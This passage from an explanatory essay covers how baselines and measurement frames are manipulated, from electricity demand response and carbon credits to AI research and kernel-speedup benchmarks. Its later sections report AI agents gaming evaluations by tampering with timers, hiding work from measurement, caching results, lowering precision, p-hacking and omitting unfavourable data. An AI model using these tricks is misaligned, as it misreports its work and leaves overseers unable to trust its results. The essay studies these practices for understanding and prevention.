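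Over those 20 months the average baseline rose by 15%, while peak demand in the area rose by only 1% to 2%. Baselines also rose with experience, measured by the number of hours in which a customer had already sold reductions. When Chen and Kleit pooled all customers, each hour of experience was associated with a baseline 9.3 kWh higher. The figure fell to 0.9 kWh when they controlled for fixed differences between customers, so most of the first figure seems to reflect which customers took part most, not what they learned. The smaller figure is better evidence of learning, and at the average experience of about 900 hours it amounts to about 800 kWh per hour, or 7% of the average baseline.

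This evidence is indirect. Chen and Kleit had no meter readings from the days that set the baseline, so they could not see whether customers ran extra equipment on those days, as Linde did. Many small customers also left during the first winter, which by itself would raise a simple average of the remaining baselines. Baselines might also have risen because customers learned when to sell reductions, not because they used more electricity.

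Chen and Kleit tested for this kind of timing with what they call a "seemingly unattractive free-money opportunity". Suppose a cool day follows several hot ones. Electricity is cheap on the cool day, so a customer who actually has to give something up to reduce demand would have earned more by selling reductions during the hot spell. But a customer who waited has a baseline set by the hot days. Its air conditioning uses less power in the cooler weather, so it can be paid for a reduction that would have happened anyway.

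In an earlier summary of the research, Chen and Kleit (2014) reported that customers used more of these opportunities as they gained experience. This suggests baseline selection, since a customer can leave the hot days in the baseline without using extra power on them. It doesn't prove intent, because some buildings may find real cuts easier in mild weather, and their managers may learn this over time. The customers had less reason to inflate their baselines than later participants, because PJM began paying more for reductions in April 2012.

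*Residential customer response to real-time pricing* (Wolak, 2006) reports a trial with 123 households in Anaheim, California. The utility paid a randomly chosen group to use less than their baseline during peak hours on critical days. These households used about 12% less than the control group during those hours, but there were signs that they used more than the control group in peak hours on the other days, which set their baselines. Random assignment makes it unlikely that weather or household size explains such a difference. The trial covered few households and only one summer, so it is weak evidence of how large the effect would be elsewhere.

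### Making more waste gas in order to destroy it

Carbon credits can create a similar incentive even when they don't depend on past performance. Under the Kyoto Protocol's Joint Implementation scheme, Russian chemical plants earned credits for destroying waste gases that would otherwise have entered the atmosphere. One of these gases, HFC-23, is a by-product of making a refrigerant. The scheme counted a tonne of it as 11,700 tonnes of carbon dioxide, so the credits could be worth far more than it cost to destroy the gas.

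The baseline was the amount of gas a plant would have released if it had not destroyed any. Without a limit based on past production, the baseline depended on how much waste gas the plant was generating at the time. Suppose a plant normally generates 100 tonnes of HFC-23 and destroys all of it. If it adjusts its process to generate 150 tonnes and destroys all of that too, it still emits none, but it earns credits for another 585,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide. A buyer can use those credits to justify real emissions elsewhere, although the extra gas would not have existed without the scheme.

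Schneider and Kollmuss (2015), in *Perverse effects of carbon markets on HFC-23 and SF6 abatement projects in Russia*, found that this appears to have happened. Every Russian project that destroyed HFC-23 or sulphur hexafluoride (SF6), another powerful greenhouse gas, produced more waste than ever before once extra waste could earn extra credits.

Waste reached record levels at all the plants just when the incentive appeared, which is strong evidence of manipulation. A change in production could explain an increase at one plant, but it explains a simultaneous increase at all of them less convincingly. However, there are no emails or testimony to support this evidence, as there were in FERC's case, and there were too few projects for a detailed statistical comparison. Forest projects can also earn credits against an exaggerated baseline, but they do so more by choosing a favourable forecast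 than by producing something to destroy.

### Managers whose good results raise next year's target

To show the ratchet effect in practice, researchers must establish that good results lead to higher targets and that managers hold back because of this.

Leone and Rock (2002), in *Empirical tests of budget ratcheting and its effect on managers' discretionary accrual choices*, studied business units of a large multinational company. When a unit beat its budget, the next budget rose by more than it fell after a shortfall of the same size. A temporary success could therefore leave a manager with a budget that was harder to meet in later years. Managers' use of discretionary accruals, accounting entries that shift profit between years, was consistent with an attempt to avoid this.

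Managers can use accruals to hide a good year without reducing their unit's sales. Accruals are therefore evidence that managers may respond to the next target, but not that they work less. The study covers a single company, and researchers have to estimate which accruals were discretionary because accounts do not record a manager's reasons.

Bouwens and Kroos (2011), in *Target ratcheting and effort reduction*, found that store managers who had performed well in the first three quarters of a year reduced their sales in the fourth. The ratchet effect should be strongest then, because a manager who is already sure of this year's bonus gains little from selling more, but those sales can still raise next year's target.

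A late fall in sales can have other causes, however. If a bonus is capped, a manager who has reached the cap may relax without thinking about next year. Luck can produce the same pattern. Suppose a store normally sells 100 units a quarter, and roadworks outside a competitor raise this to 110 for the first three quarters. When the roadworks end, sales fall by 9%, back to 100. If the owner bases the next target on the annual total, the target rises from 400 to 430. This looks like a ratchet effect, even though the manager worked equally hard all year.

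Matejka, Mahlendorf and Schäffer (2024) argue that earlier tests could find a ratchet effect where there was none. In their own study of senior managers, they also found that targets rose after good results, but they rejected the ratchet effect. This result deserves as much weight as the positive ones because it suggests that an owner who raises targets after a good year may give managers a reason to hold back, but they need not act on it.

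A rise in the target may not even be a punishment for good work. If demand for a product grows, it can affect both numbers:

growing demand → this year's sales

growing demand → next year's target

When demand rises, sales and the next target rise together, even if the owner ignores how hard the manager worked. If demand remains high, the new target may be no harder to reach than the old one. A higher target discourages effort only if the effort itself caused the increase and the increase more than offsets how much easier next year's task has become.

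The studies may also disagree because they cover different jobs. A store manager may have one sales figure to meet and little say over next year's target. Senior managers may also care about promotion or the value of their shares, and can explain to the owner why a good year was unusual. These differences could explain the null result, but comparing separate studies cannot confirm that they do.

### Schools that keep their pupils for another year

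North Carolina's school accountability scheme offers a cleaner test because only some schools faced the next target. The state paid staff bonuses when pupils' test scores improved by more than a formula predicted from earlier scores. This "value-added" target was meant to measure what a school contributed, not how able its pupils already were. If a school raised a pupil's score in fifth grade, the pupil needed a higher score in sixth grade to show the same growth.

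Many schools end at fifth grade, so the harder target falls on the pupil's next school. Schools that run to eighth grade have to meet that target themselves, which gives them a reason to hold back in fifth grade. Similarly, a manager who is staying another year gains less from a bonus than one who is about to leave.

*The Dynamic Effects of Educational Accountability* (Macartney, 2016) found ratchet effects by comparing schools with different grade ranges. Schools distorted their teaching less when the same pupils' scores would count for fewer remaining years.

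This design deals with two of the problems in the store study. Schools ending at fifth grade and those ending at eighth could both relax after earning their bonus or have a lucky group of pupils, so these possibilities are unlikely to explain a difference between them. Schools with different grade ranges may still differ in other ways. Macartney used a triple-difference comparison, which removes many of these differences by comparing changes instead of levels. Even so, the conclusion that schools put in less effort rests on test scores, not on observations of teachers choosing to teach less. A school could also respond by assigning its teachers differently, without any of them working less hard.

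### Why some people do not take the opportunity

The evidence is strongest for Rumford, Lincoln and Linde, where records show what the firms did and why it raised their payments. In Russia and North Carolina, researchers inferred manipulation from changes that followed the incentive. The evidence about ordinary electricity customers and managers is more open to other explanations.

Where manipulation is absent, people may not know that it would be profitable. Rumford did not come up with its plan alone, and its managers repeatedly asked the consultancy whether the plan was legitimate. Around Philadelphia, more experience was linked to higher baselines, which also suggests that customers need time to learn the rules. Even customers who understand the rules may find the gain too small to justify manipulation, as Ellman and Xiao calculated for New York customers without a battery.

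Fear of punishment can also outweigh a large gain, but only if the punishment is credible. Rumford spent $120,000 to receive $2.84 million, a profit of about $2.72 million. If it had expected to pay the full $12.84 million in penalty and returned proceeds when caught, the plan would have been profitable on average only if the chance of this was below 21%. At the $3.04 million that FERC eventually accepted, it would have been profitable at any chance below 89%. (These figures leave out legal costs and damage to the mill's reputation.)

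Some people also refuse to manipulate because they think it is wrong or take pride in doing the job well. Field studies cannot easily separate these motives from ignorance or fear, since all of them produce the same ordinary meter readings. A finding of no manipulation is therefore a reliable guide to other settings only if the same reason for restraint exists there.

### How much carries over to AI agents

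Seven days of high load raise the baseline for the next 38 days, whether a manager or a program controls the machines. Linde's strategy required only MISO's formula and a production plan, so a program that minimizes electricity costs over several months could find it too.

Human restraint is a much weaker guide to how AI agents will behave. A company can lose its reputation and a consultant can face a personal fine, but an AI agent has a reason to avoid these outcomes only if its objective or training accounts for them. A language model trained to question suspicious instructions might respond as the doubtful Rumford managers did. The null result for senior managers does not establish that AI agents would show similar restraint, because an agent trained on a single score has no career to protect and may have nothing else to gain from good work.

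In other respects, people may be more prone to manipulate than an AI agent. A manager remembers last year's target and expects to face the next one. A program whose training rewards each period separately has no incentive to lower the baseline for the next period, like a school whose pupils will move elsewhere. Cho and colleagues' language models, which spoiled their first answers, were more like a school that keeps its pupils and can benefit later from their low starting scores.

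Researchers can also compare copies of the same AI agent when the baseline counts towards later rewards and when it does not, which was impossible with the mills. For Rumford, FERC had to use the mill's habits, fuel prices and the hours when somebody turned down the generator to work out what an ordinary week would have looked like.

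## Choosing a favourable comparison

An agent that selects its baseline only chooses what to compare the result with, and doesn't falsify any records or change what happened. Such a choice can also make a result look better than it is without anyone intending it, as happened with road deaths in Connecticut.

In 1955, 324 people died on Connecticut's roads, the most in any year of that decade. Two days before Christmas, Governor Abraham Ribicoff announced that drivers convicted of speeding would lose their licences for 30 days on a first offence. Deaths fell by 12.3% to 284 in 1956, and Ribicoff credited the crackdown with saving 40 lives.

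In *The Connecticut Crackdown on Speeding* (1968), Campbell and Ross pointed out that the record year had probably prompted the crackdown. Governors tend to act after exceptionally bad years, which are usually due in part to bad luck that may not recur. The next year's figure will therefore tend to be closer to the average whatever the governor does, a tendency called regression to the mean.

The expected fall is easy to calculate if the long-run average μ is stable. Let r be the correlation between one year's figure and the next. After a baseline year of B, the expected figure is μ + r × (B − μ), so the expected fall is (1 − r) × (B − μ). Suppose, for illustration, that Connecticut averaged 290 deaths a year. If each year were independent of the last (r = 0), the expected figure after a year with 324 deaths would be 290, a fall of 10.5% with no crackdown. If half of any excess carried over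 (r = 0.5), the expected fall would be 5.2%.

The same effect can be enough to meet a growth target. Suppose the warehouse's monthly figures are independent and normally distributed, with a mean of 1,000 orders a day and a standard deviation of 100. The worst tenth of months average about 825 orders a day. If the owner demands improvement only after such a month, output will on average return to 1,000 the next month, a gain of 21%.

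Campbell and Ross contrast the crackdown with a tornado. Researchers can compare a town before and after a tornado with some confidence, because the earlier figures did not cause the tornado. A before-and-after comparison can mislead when the baseline's value determines when the comparison starts.

Campbell and Ross compared Connecticut with New York, New Jersey, Rhode Island and Massachusetts. Deaths per head fell in all five states in 1956, and fell further in Rhode Island than in Connecticut. But over the next three years Rhode Island's rate rose while Connecticut's kept falling, and Connecticut improved steadily relative to the other four states taken together. Regression to the mean can explain a drop after a record year, but it poorly explains three more years of relative improvement. Campbell and Ross did not conclude that the crackdown had failed, but they found "no unequivocal proof"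 that it had caused the sustained decline.

State officials relied on different comparisons as the figures changed. At the end of June 1956, deaths were 15% lower than in the first half of 1955, and Ribicoff cited both that fall and the contrast with the national trend. By the beginning of September, 194 people had died, against 195 in the same period of 1955. The authorities then defended the crackdown by noting that deaths across the country had risen by 7% and that people had driven 100 million more miles in Connecticut. Both points are reasonable, and arguably more informative than the raw totals. But at the end of the year, when the raw totals again showed a clear fall, Ribicoff used them to claim that forty lives had been saved.

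### The weakest of several baselines

An agent that can choose among several baselines does not have to wait for a bad month. Suppose the warehouse's monthly figures vary as before, the agent ships an ordinary 1,000 orders a day, and it may compare this with any one of k earlier months. The weakest of those months is on average

μ − σ × m,

where σ is the standard deviation and m is the average of the largest of k draws from a standard normal distribution.

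| Months to choose from | m | Weakest month, on average | Apparent gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1,000 | 0% |
| 2 | 0.56 | 944 | 6.0% |
| 5 | 1.16 | 884 | 13.2% |
| 12 | 1.63 | 837 | 19.5% |
| 20 | 1.87 | 813 | 23.0% |

(The last column divides 1,000 by the average weakest month. Averaging the percentages themselves gives figures up to about one point higher.)

Choosing freely among twelve months therefore comes close to meeting a 20% target with no real improvement. Increasing the choice from one month to five adds more to the apparent gain than increasing it from five to twenty. The gain is smaller when the figures are less noisy, falling to 8.9% for twelve months if the standard deviation is 50 instead of 100. It is also smaller if the months' figures rise and fall together, but it can be larger if some months are reliably slow, as February may be.

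The owner cannot tell from the report how the comparison month was chosen. A 19.5% gain over a month the owner named in advance looks the same as a 19.5% gain over the worst of twelve months.

Agents can select outcomes in the same way. *AutoResearch at Production Scale* (2026) describes AI agents that rewrote the code of a retrieval system over about ten weeks. On the best of eleven evaluation dates, their best result was 1.82 times the score of a version tuned by hand in four engineer-weeks, and 2.45 times the score of the system then in use. Averaged over all eleven dates, the result was 1.63 times the hand-tuned score. The same work can be reported as a gain of 63%, 82% or 145%. The paper gives all three figures, so readers can choose which to use.

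### Weak baselines in machine-learning research

A researcher who proposes a new method has to show that it beats existing ones, and usually decides which existing ones to test and how carefully to set them up. *Weak baselines and reporting biases lead to overoptimism in machine learning* (McGreivy and Hakim, 2024) examines such comparisons for methods that solve the equations describing fluids such as air and water. Computers solve these equations approximately, trading accuracy for speed, and many researchers have trained neural networks to solve them faster.

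McGreivy and Hakim set two rules for a fair comparison. The two methods must be equally accurate or take equally long, and the conventional method must be an efficient one for the problem. Without the first rule, a researcher could make a conventional method look far faster than itself by running it once at high precision and once at low.

McGreivy and Hakim found 82 articles that compared the speed or cost of machine learning and conventional methods, of which 76 claimed that machine learning won. Sixty of those 76, or 79%, broke at least one of the rules. They then repeated ten of the comparisons with stronger baselines, and the conventional method won seven of them. In the most cited of the ten articles, the neural network's speed advantage fell from 1,000 times to 7 times. In another, a 1,000-fold advantage became a 10-fold disadvantage. Articles with fair comparisons also tended to report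 smaller gains, as one would expect if weak baselines produce many of the large gains.

Ignorance may explain much of this. McGreivy and Hakim note that machine-learning researchers often lack expertise in numerical methods, that specialists in those methods publish few benchmarks, and that even experienced people find it hard to predict which method will be fastest. But ignorance cannot explain why three articles reported a stronger baseline in the body than in the abstract. It also does not easily explain which comparisons appear at all. Of the 76 articles that claimed to outperform conventional solvers, 80% mentioned efficiency relative to those solvers in the abstract, compared with only 8% of a sample of 60 articles on a technique that researchers know to be slower.

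McGreivy and Hakim describe this as evidence of biased reporting, but not proof. They attribute it to both good intentions and bad incentives, since people who hope to find uses for machine learning have little interest in reporting where it is useless. Their count covers only one area of research, so the 79% is not a rate for machine learning in general.

A dispute about language models shows how hard it can be to establish the right baseline. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu (2025) examined seven popular papers on reinforcement learning, some of which reported that models got better at mathematics even when the rewards were random or came from the model's own confidence. In most of the papers, the model's score before training was well below its score in other evaluations. In several cases, even the score after training was lower than the score other evaluations had found for the untrained model.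 The suspected causes were mundane, such as failing to recognize answers in an unexpected format or cutting off long responses.

The paper on random rewards reported that one model started at about 49% on a set of 500 mathematics problems and gained 21.4 points after training with random rewards. Chandak and colleagues preferred a baseline of 64.3%, which would reduce the gain to only about 6 points.

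That subtraction mixes two evaluations, as a reader objected in the replies to *Incorrect baseline evaluations call into question recent LLM-RL claims*, the version of the analysis on the forum LessWrong. A better evaluation might also add 15 points to the trained model's score, which would leave the original gain unchanged. The analysts agreed that somebody should test all the models in the same way, but said that to their knowledge the trained models from the papers had not been released. The reader then suggested the narrower conclusion that the papers gave insufficient evidence for their claims.

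Lyu (2026), in *Same Answer, New Box*, later ran this kind of test on other models. Models trained with reinforcement learning on mathematics, and the models they started from, answered multiple-choice questions in other subjects. When commonly used programs read the answers, the average gain from training was 22.5 points. When Lyu read the same responses with a program that recognized a stated answer wherever it appeared, the gain was 4.0 points. Before training, the models had often written the right answer in ordinary text, where the usual programs did not find it.

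This supports the suspicion that researchers underrate untrained models, but not in every setting. In ordinary mathematics problems, both versions already wrote their answers in the expected place, so programs that check only there missed almost nothing. For one larger pair of models, almost none of the gain on multiple-choice questions came from the format. The effect of random rewards remains unexplained. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) lists three competing explanations, including that the model had already seen the test problems. Given the first 60% of a problem, the model reconstructed the rest in 54.6% of cases, compared with 3.8% for a model from another family.

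A baseline is sometimes weak by accident. In *SFT-then-RL Outperforms Mixed-Policy Methods for LLM Reasoning*, Limozin, Durech and colleagues (2026) investigated several papers that claimed to improve on the standard way of training models to reason, which is to imitate worked solutions and then use reinforcement learning. Two bugs in widely used software had weakened the imitation stage, one of them by silently discarding most of the data in each training update. Fixing both raised the average score after that stage from 48.3 to 54.0. The full standard procedure then scored 57.0 on mathematics, compared with 53.2 for the best of the new methods.

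The new methods ran on different software, so the more damaging bug affected only the baseline. Researchers in several independent studies missed it, perhaps because they had no reason to look for a fault when the baseline performed poorly. They would probably have looked if it had held back their own method.

### When AI agents do the research

AI agents now run experiments and write papers, which could multiply the number of comparisons from which to pick the best. In *Inference after coding agents* (2026), agents reanalysed data from a study that measured employment among other outcomes. Their p-values clustered just below 0.05, the usual threshold for statistical significance. (A p-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme if there were no real effect.) The clustering came mostly from trying alternatives to the original analysis, including different measures of employment.

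Yet two AI reviewers judged up to 99.5% of the agents' analyses methodologically sound. Each of twelve months may be a reasonable baseline for the warehouse, but choosing one after seeing the results introduces bias. A reviewer who sees only the final analysis cannot detect that bias. The behaviour also varied between models and settings, so not every agent does it.

Other evidence is weaker. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), researchers whose own papers covered the same questions reviewed two papers by agents and rejected both. One reviewer thought one paper's results were clearly the product of "post hoc choices", but this is a single person's judgement. In *Autoresearch with Coding Agents* (2026), agents improved a program for analysing Quran recitations by a factor of 3 to 25 over a baseline that the paper openly describes as an empty program. The improvement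 shows that the agents' program works, but not that it is better than what a competent engineer would have written.

*How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) audited 117 papers written by agents and found invented results, experiments that were too small, and experiments that did not match the plan. It did not list weak baselines among the main problems. However, its human inspection concentrated on whether the reported numbers and references were genuine, and a weak baseline would pass that check because its number is genuine.

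An agent's choice can also be arbitrary. *The More You Automate, the Less You See* (2025) describes a test in which Agent Laboratory, an automated research system, chose from a list of datasets to evaluate its method on. Over 945 selections, the choice depended heavily on a dataset's position in the list. If the easy datasets happened to be in the favoured positions, the results would look as flattering as if the system had chosen them deliberately.

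Comparisons between AI agents and people need a fair human baseline. Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* reports that its model Claude outscored 28 human safety researchers who each had up to eight hours to devise a method. Only Claude could test and revise its proposals. Anthropic points out this difference and does not treat the result as a direct comparison.

AI can also supply stronger baselines. Ellington, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Automatic Construction of Strong Simple Baselines*, took 36 prediction tasks from papers that had each introduced a new neural network in a leading scientific journal. They asked a language model to write an ordinary program for each task, with a limit of 30 minutes' running time. On 12 tasks, the typical program did at least as well as the published network.

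Ellington and colleagues also report that the programs recovered a median of 95.5% of the gap between a trivial predictor, such as one that always guesses the average, and the published network. This figure also depends on a baseline, the trivial predictor's score. Suppose the network scores 91 and the simple program 89. If the trivial predictor scores 50, the program has closed 95% of the gap, but if it scores 80, the program has closed only 82%. The count of 12 in 36 does not depend on the trivial predictor, but it covers only papers whose data were public, and the language model could read the published score for most tasks.

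### Pay, profits and forests

Companies often set a chief executive's pay by looking at what similar companies pay, which gives the executive an interest in a high baseline. Suppose nine companies pay $4 million, $5 million and so on up to $12 million, and the board aims for the middle of the group, $8 million. If the board decides that the three lowest payers are not comparable, the middle rises to $9.5 million. In 2010 the finance researchers Michael Faulkender and Jun Yang reported that American companies appeared to favour peers with highly paid chief executives, even after allowing for industry, size and other characteristics. The tendency was stronger where the chief executive also chaired the board.

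A company with an unusually talented executive may have good reason to compare itself with companies that pay well, since those companies might hire the executive away. Ana Albuquerque, Gus De Franco and Rodrigo Verdi later argued that talent accounts for most of the link between highly paid peers and high pay. Talent is difficult to observe, so the two explanations are hard to separate.

Selective comparison is easier to test for in profit announcements. Suppose a firm earned $100 million last year, including $15 million from selling a building, and earns $95 million this year. Profit has fallen by 5%. If the firm reminds investors of the sale, they may compare $95 million with $85 million and see growth of 11.8%. The reminder is fair because the gain from the sale will not recur. A one-off loss last year should be mentioned for the same reason, but that would raise the baseline. Catherine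 Schrand and Beverly Walther found in 2000 that managers were more likely to mention a past gain of this kind than a past loss. Each reminder is defensible on its own, but the imbalance is evidence of selection, as it was when the warehouse agent reported only the scanner errors in its favour.

Forest carbon credits depend on a counterfactual baseline, an estimate of how much forest would have disappeared without the project. Suppose a protected area loses 100 hectares a year. If the project's developers base their estimate on a region where clearing is common, they might predict a loss of 300 hectares and claim credit for saving 200. If they choose a region with less clearing, they might predict a loss of 120 hectares and claim only 20.

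In 2023 Thales West and colleagues compared the forests in 26 projects, across six countries, with similar forests that had no project. Most projects had not significantly reduced deforestation, and the rest had reduced it by much less than they claimed. These gaps could have arisen even if developers chose their forecasts honestly. Clearing can slow for reasons no one foresaw, such as a change of government policy, and a forecast based on years of unusually heavy clearing will tend to be too high because of regression to the mean. The researchers also had to choose their comparison forests, and a poor match would bias their estimates.

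### AI progress compared with when?

Anyone measuring whether AI progress is speeding up has to choose an earlier period to compare it with. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, made such a comparison in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's summary, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the rate it achieved between March 2024 and October 2025.

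The main evidence is an index combining many benchmarks, on which progress since October 2025 has been 1.9 times as fast as before. Other reasonable analyses give figures from 1.1 to 2.9. Including models from other developers lowers the estimate to 1.4. METR suggests this drop may be because Anthropic's earlier figures were too low, or because its models are less closely tuned to benchmarks than other developers' models.

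The reference period matters because AI progress had already sped up by then. METR also measures the length of tasks that AI systems can complete, based on how long the tasks take humans. The forum post *METR Time Horizons* reports that this length originally doubled every seven months, but doubled about every 3.5 months for models from 2024 onwards. If it now doubled every 1.75 months, progress would be twice as fast as the recent trend and four times as fast as the original one. The index may not have sped up in the same way, but on this evidence "twice as fast" means twice an already rapid pace.

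The end date of the reference period also affects the result. Suppose progress ran at a steady rate of 1 for the 19 months up to October 2025 and at 1.9 from then on. If the reference period also included the next six months, its average would rise to about 1.2, and the same current pace would count as an acceleration of 1.6 instead of 1.9.

A reference period can already include some of the effect being measured. METR guesses that AI itself accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, as Lorica (2026) also reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*. But researchers were already using AI tools in 2024 and 2025. If those tools made progress 20% faster, a pace twice that of the reference period is 2.4 times the unaided pace. The figure of 2 is right for judging whether research has recently sped up, but it understates AI's total contribution.

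Such ratios matter most when a company has promised to take precautions once the ratio passes a certain level. In its public risk report of August 2026, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, but not yet twofold. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR calculated from the private version of that report that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97. If the reference pace had been 1.5% slower, that indicator would have been 2. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the July models was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

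A developer that wants to stay below such a threshold benefits from a high baseline, so it would do better to compare itself with a recent, fast period than with an older, slower one. It might prefer the slower period when telling investors how quickly it is advancing. Anthropic is not known to have chosen baselines in this way. According to Brinsa, the private document described its estimate as more likely too high than too low, but also said that the company might plausibly exceed a factor of 2 overall. Outsiders cannot settle the question by recalculating with other periods, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said it made the redactions to keep confidential information from speeding up other developers.

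A reference period that moves forward each year would hide even rapid acceleration. Suppose a developer has to act only if its pace is at least twice the previous year's, and the pace rises by 80% every year. The developer never reaches the threshold, although after three years it is advancing 5.8 times as fast as at the start.

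## Changing how the result is measured

An agent can leave the baseline unchanged and still report a false gain by changing the definitions, scope or instruments only for the later measurement.

Suppose the warehouse owner asks for 20% more orders per hour of labour. Last month the warehouse shipped 1,000 orders a day with 100 hours of labour, or 10 per hour, and its staff work no faster this month.

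- *Definitions* settle what counts. If the agent includes 200 orders a day that customers cancelled before collection, it reports 12 orders per hour.
- *Scope* settles which costs and resources enter the figure. If agency staff work 20 of the 100 hours and the agent leaves them out, it reports 12.5.
- *Instruments* produce the number. If the agent alters the time clock so that it records 80 hours instead of 100, it also reports 12.5.

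An auditor could find the cancelled orders in the warehouse's own records and the missing hours on the agency's invoices, but might detect the altered clock only by comparing it with another clock.

### Waiting times in England

The British government that took office in 1997 had promised to cut the number of people waiting for hospital treatment by 100,000 from the level it inherited. Hospitals in England were also not supposed to let anyone wait longer than 18 months. The official list left out patients whom hospitals had recorded as suspended, meaning they were temporarily unavailable, for example because of another illness or a holiday.

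In December 2001 the National Audit Office, which examines public spending, reported that nine NHS trusts, the bodies that run hospitals, had inappropriately adjusted their waiting lists, affecting nearly 6,000 patient records. Hospitals could suspend patients from the list for sensible reasons, such as being away and unavailable for surgery. Some staff stretched this exception to cover patients who should have stayed on the list, which improved the figures without treating anyone. The nine trusts were a small minority, so this doesn't mean that the national figures were false.

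The promise to cut the list also didn't cover patients still waiting for a first appointment, because patients joined the list only after a specialist had decided to admit them. A hospital that saw new patients more slowly would therefore have had a shorter list.

Gwyn Bevan and Christopher Hood described similar problems in emergency care in *What's Measured Is What Matters* (2006). Emergency departments had to deal with patients within four hours, and some patients waited in ambulances outside until the department was confident of meeting that limit. The recorded times were accurate but left out the wait in the ambulance. Ambulance services had to reach most life-threatening emergencies within eight minutes, and inspectors found that about a third of the services had "corrected" some recorded response times to below eight minutes. The services also disagreed on what was life-threatening,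 with some putting fewer than 10% of emergency calls in that category and others more than 50%.

The four-hour and eight-minute limits were absolute targets, which a change of frame defeats as easily as relative ones.

### Speedup tasks

Much of the recent evidence about AI agents comes from tasks in which they make a program run faster and are scored on the speedup over a baseline. Most of these programs are kernels, small programs that carry out one calculation on a graphics processor, such as multiplying two tables of numbers. The scoring system checks that the new kernel gives the right result and measures how long the kernel takes to run.

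*SOL-ExecBench* (Lin, Modi and colleagues, 2026), published by the chip maker NVIDIA, gives one of the most detailed counts of submissions that game an evaluation. AI agents optimized kernels for 235 problems taken from current AI models. Automatic checks and a language model that read the code rejected 589 submissions, or 14.5%, for gaming the evaluation. The table sorts them by the part of the frame they changed. The last row is the total minus the four largest groups.

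| What the program did | Submissions | Share of all submissions | Part of the frame |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calculated with less precise numbers | 259 | 6.4% | Definition of a correct result |
| Altered the timing functions | 134 | 3.3% | Instrument |
| Did work where the timer did not record it | 100 | 2.5% | Scope |
| Returned stored results | 67 | 1.6% | Scope |
| Other | 29 | 0.7% | Mostly scope |

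These counts include only the exploits that the checks caught, and nobody knows how many got through. Even a modest rate of exploits can decide the final result, because an optimizer keeps the fastest program it finds. If each of ten submissions for a problem independently had a 14.5% chance of being an exploit, the chance of at least one exploit would be 79%. Without the checks, an exploit would often look like the fastest program.

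### Looser standards for a correct result

A kernel that calculates with 16-bit numbers instead of 32-bit ones is usually faster but less exact. Lin and colleagues accept lower precision if the input and output formats match and the errors stay within tight limits, because some problems don't need all 32 bits. Lowering precision is the most common exploit in their count, but it is also an ordinary optimization when the owner allows it, and only the error limit distinguishes the two.

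A difference in numerical precision can distort a comparison even if the agent follows every rule. *KernelBench-Verified* (2026) re-examines KernelBench, a popular set of kernel tasks, and corrects its baseline to use TF32, a faster and less exact number format. Without this correction, a kernel that uses TF32 gets credit for a speed that the baseline could also have reached.

Hidden tests are the other correction in *KernelBench-Verified*. *JustGoal* (2026) gives an example of why they matter. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had to write a kernel that replaces negative numbers with zero. For the known test input sizes, its kernel returned the input unchanged, which is correct only when the input contains no negative numbers. The apparent speedup was 374 times.

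Larger software projects offer more ways to lower the standard. GSO is a benchmark in which models speed up real software and must reach at least 95% of a human expert's speedup. Shetty and Jain (2025) had GPT-5 judge several times whether each attempt gamed the benchmark, and took the majority verdict. On average, 30% of attempts did. Correctness tests caught many of these, but 18% of all attempts gamed the benchmark and still passed the tests. For some reasoning models, such as OpenAI's o3, that figure was as high as 30%. Among other things, the models deleted features and wrote code that suited only the tests.

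Hack rates fell as Shetty and Jain required larger speedups, because many of the hacks produced only small ones. The rates also depend on how well GPT-5 detected hacks. Shetty and Jain refined its detection by checking hundreds of the hacks it had flagged, which does more to reduce false positives than missed hacks.

Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026), in *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, tested the same weakness in simulated office work. In one simulation, a model has to record confirmed sales on the last day of the quarter, but there are too few valid ones to meet its quota. It can meet the quota by logging a colleague's sale or one with too large a discount, which changes the definition of a sale. In another, a customer service model is told to send every customer a link for rating its work, but it can leave out the angry ones, which changes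 the scope of the average rating. Every leading model they tested gamed its instructions at least some of the time in most of their eight settings.

### Work outside the timed period

A timer can be accurate and still miss most of the work. If it records only a fraction f of the time a program takes, then

reported speedup = true speedup / f.

If an agent hides 95% of an unchanged program's running time from the measurement, the program appears 20 times as fast. The apparent speedup has no upper limit, because it keeps growing as the agent brings f, the fraction of the running time that is measured, closer to zero.

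Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *CUDA-L1*, found this loophole while training a model to write faster kernels by rewarding speedup. A graphics processor can work through several queues of instructions at once, but the timer measured only the main queue. Of 250 programs, 82 moved work to other queues, and the overall speedup appeared to be 18 times. If that figure is a plain average and the other 168 programs were on average 3 times as fast as the baseline, the 82 must have appeared about 49 times as fast and contributed nearly nine tenths of the average. After Li and colleagues made the timer wait for every queue and added other safeguards, the average speedup was 3.12 times and the median 1.42.

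Storing results has a similar effect, because the program does the work once and then repeats the answer during the timed runs. Budanaz, Paleari and colleagues (2026) measured this effect in *HPCAgent-Bench* by weakening their own safeguards. When every run used the same inputs, one model's program scored a 5,309-fold speedup. It was still 20 times faster on fresh inputs, so the program was a real improvement, but storing results had multiplied its score by about 265.

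An enormous speedup can be genuine, however. In *Agentic Kernel Optimization*, Luo, Li and colleagues (2026) saw false speedups above 1,000 times in early runs on one task, again from stored results. But on another task, they accepted as genuine a finished kernel that was 1,101 times as fast as a plain reference program. It was only about 21 times as fast as FlashInfer, an existing library of optimized kernels. A weak baseline produces huge genuine ratios, which make false ones harder to recognize.

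Scope also includes the equipment a program may use and the amount of work it has to do. In a test of programs for ordinary processors, Budanaz and colleagues caught two that secretly sent their calculations to a graphics processor. Without a check on which device did the work, these would have counted as faster programs for the ordinary processor. The model that Li and colleagues trained learned to shrink the problem, for instance by processing fewer items than the task required. In both cases the running times were measured correctly, but they were not comparable with the baseline because the hardware or the amount of work had changed.

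### Altered clocks and scoring programs

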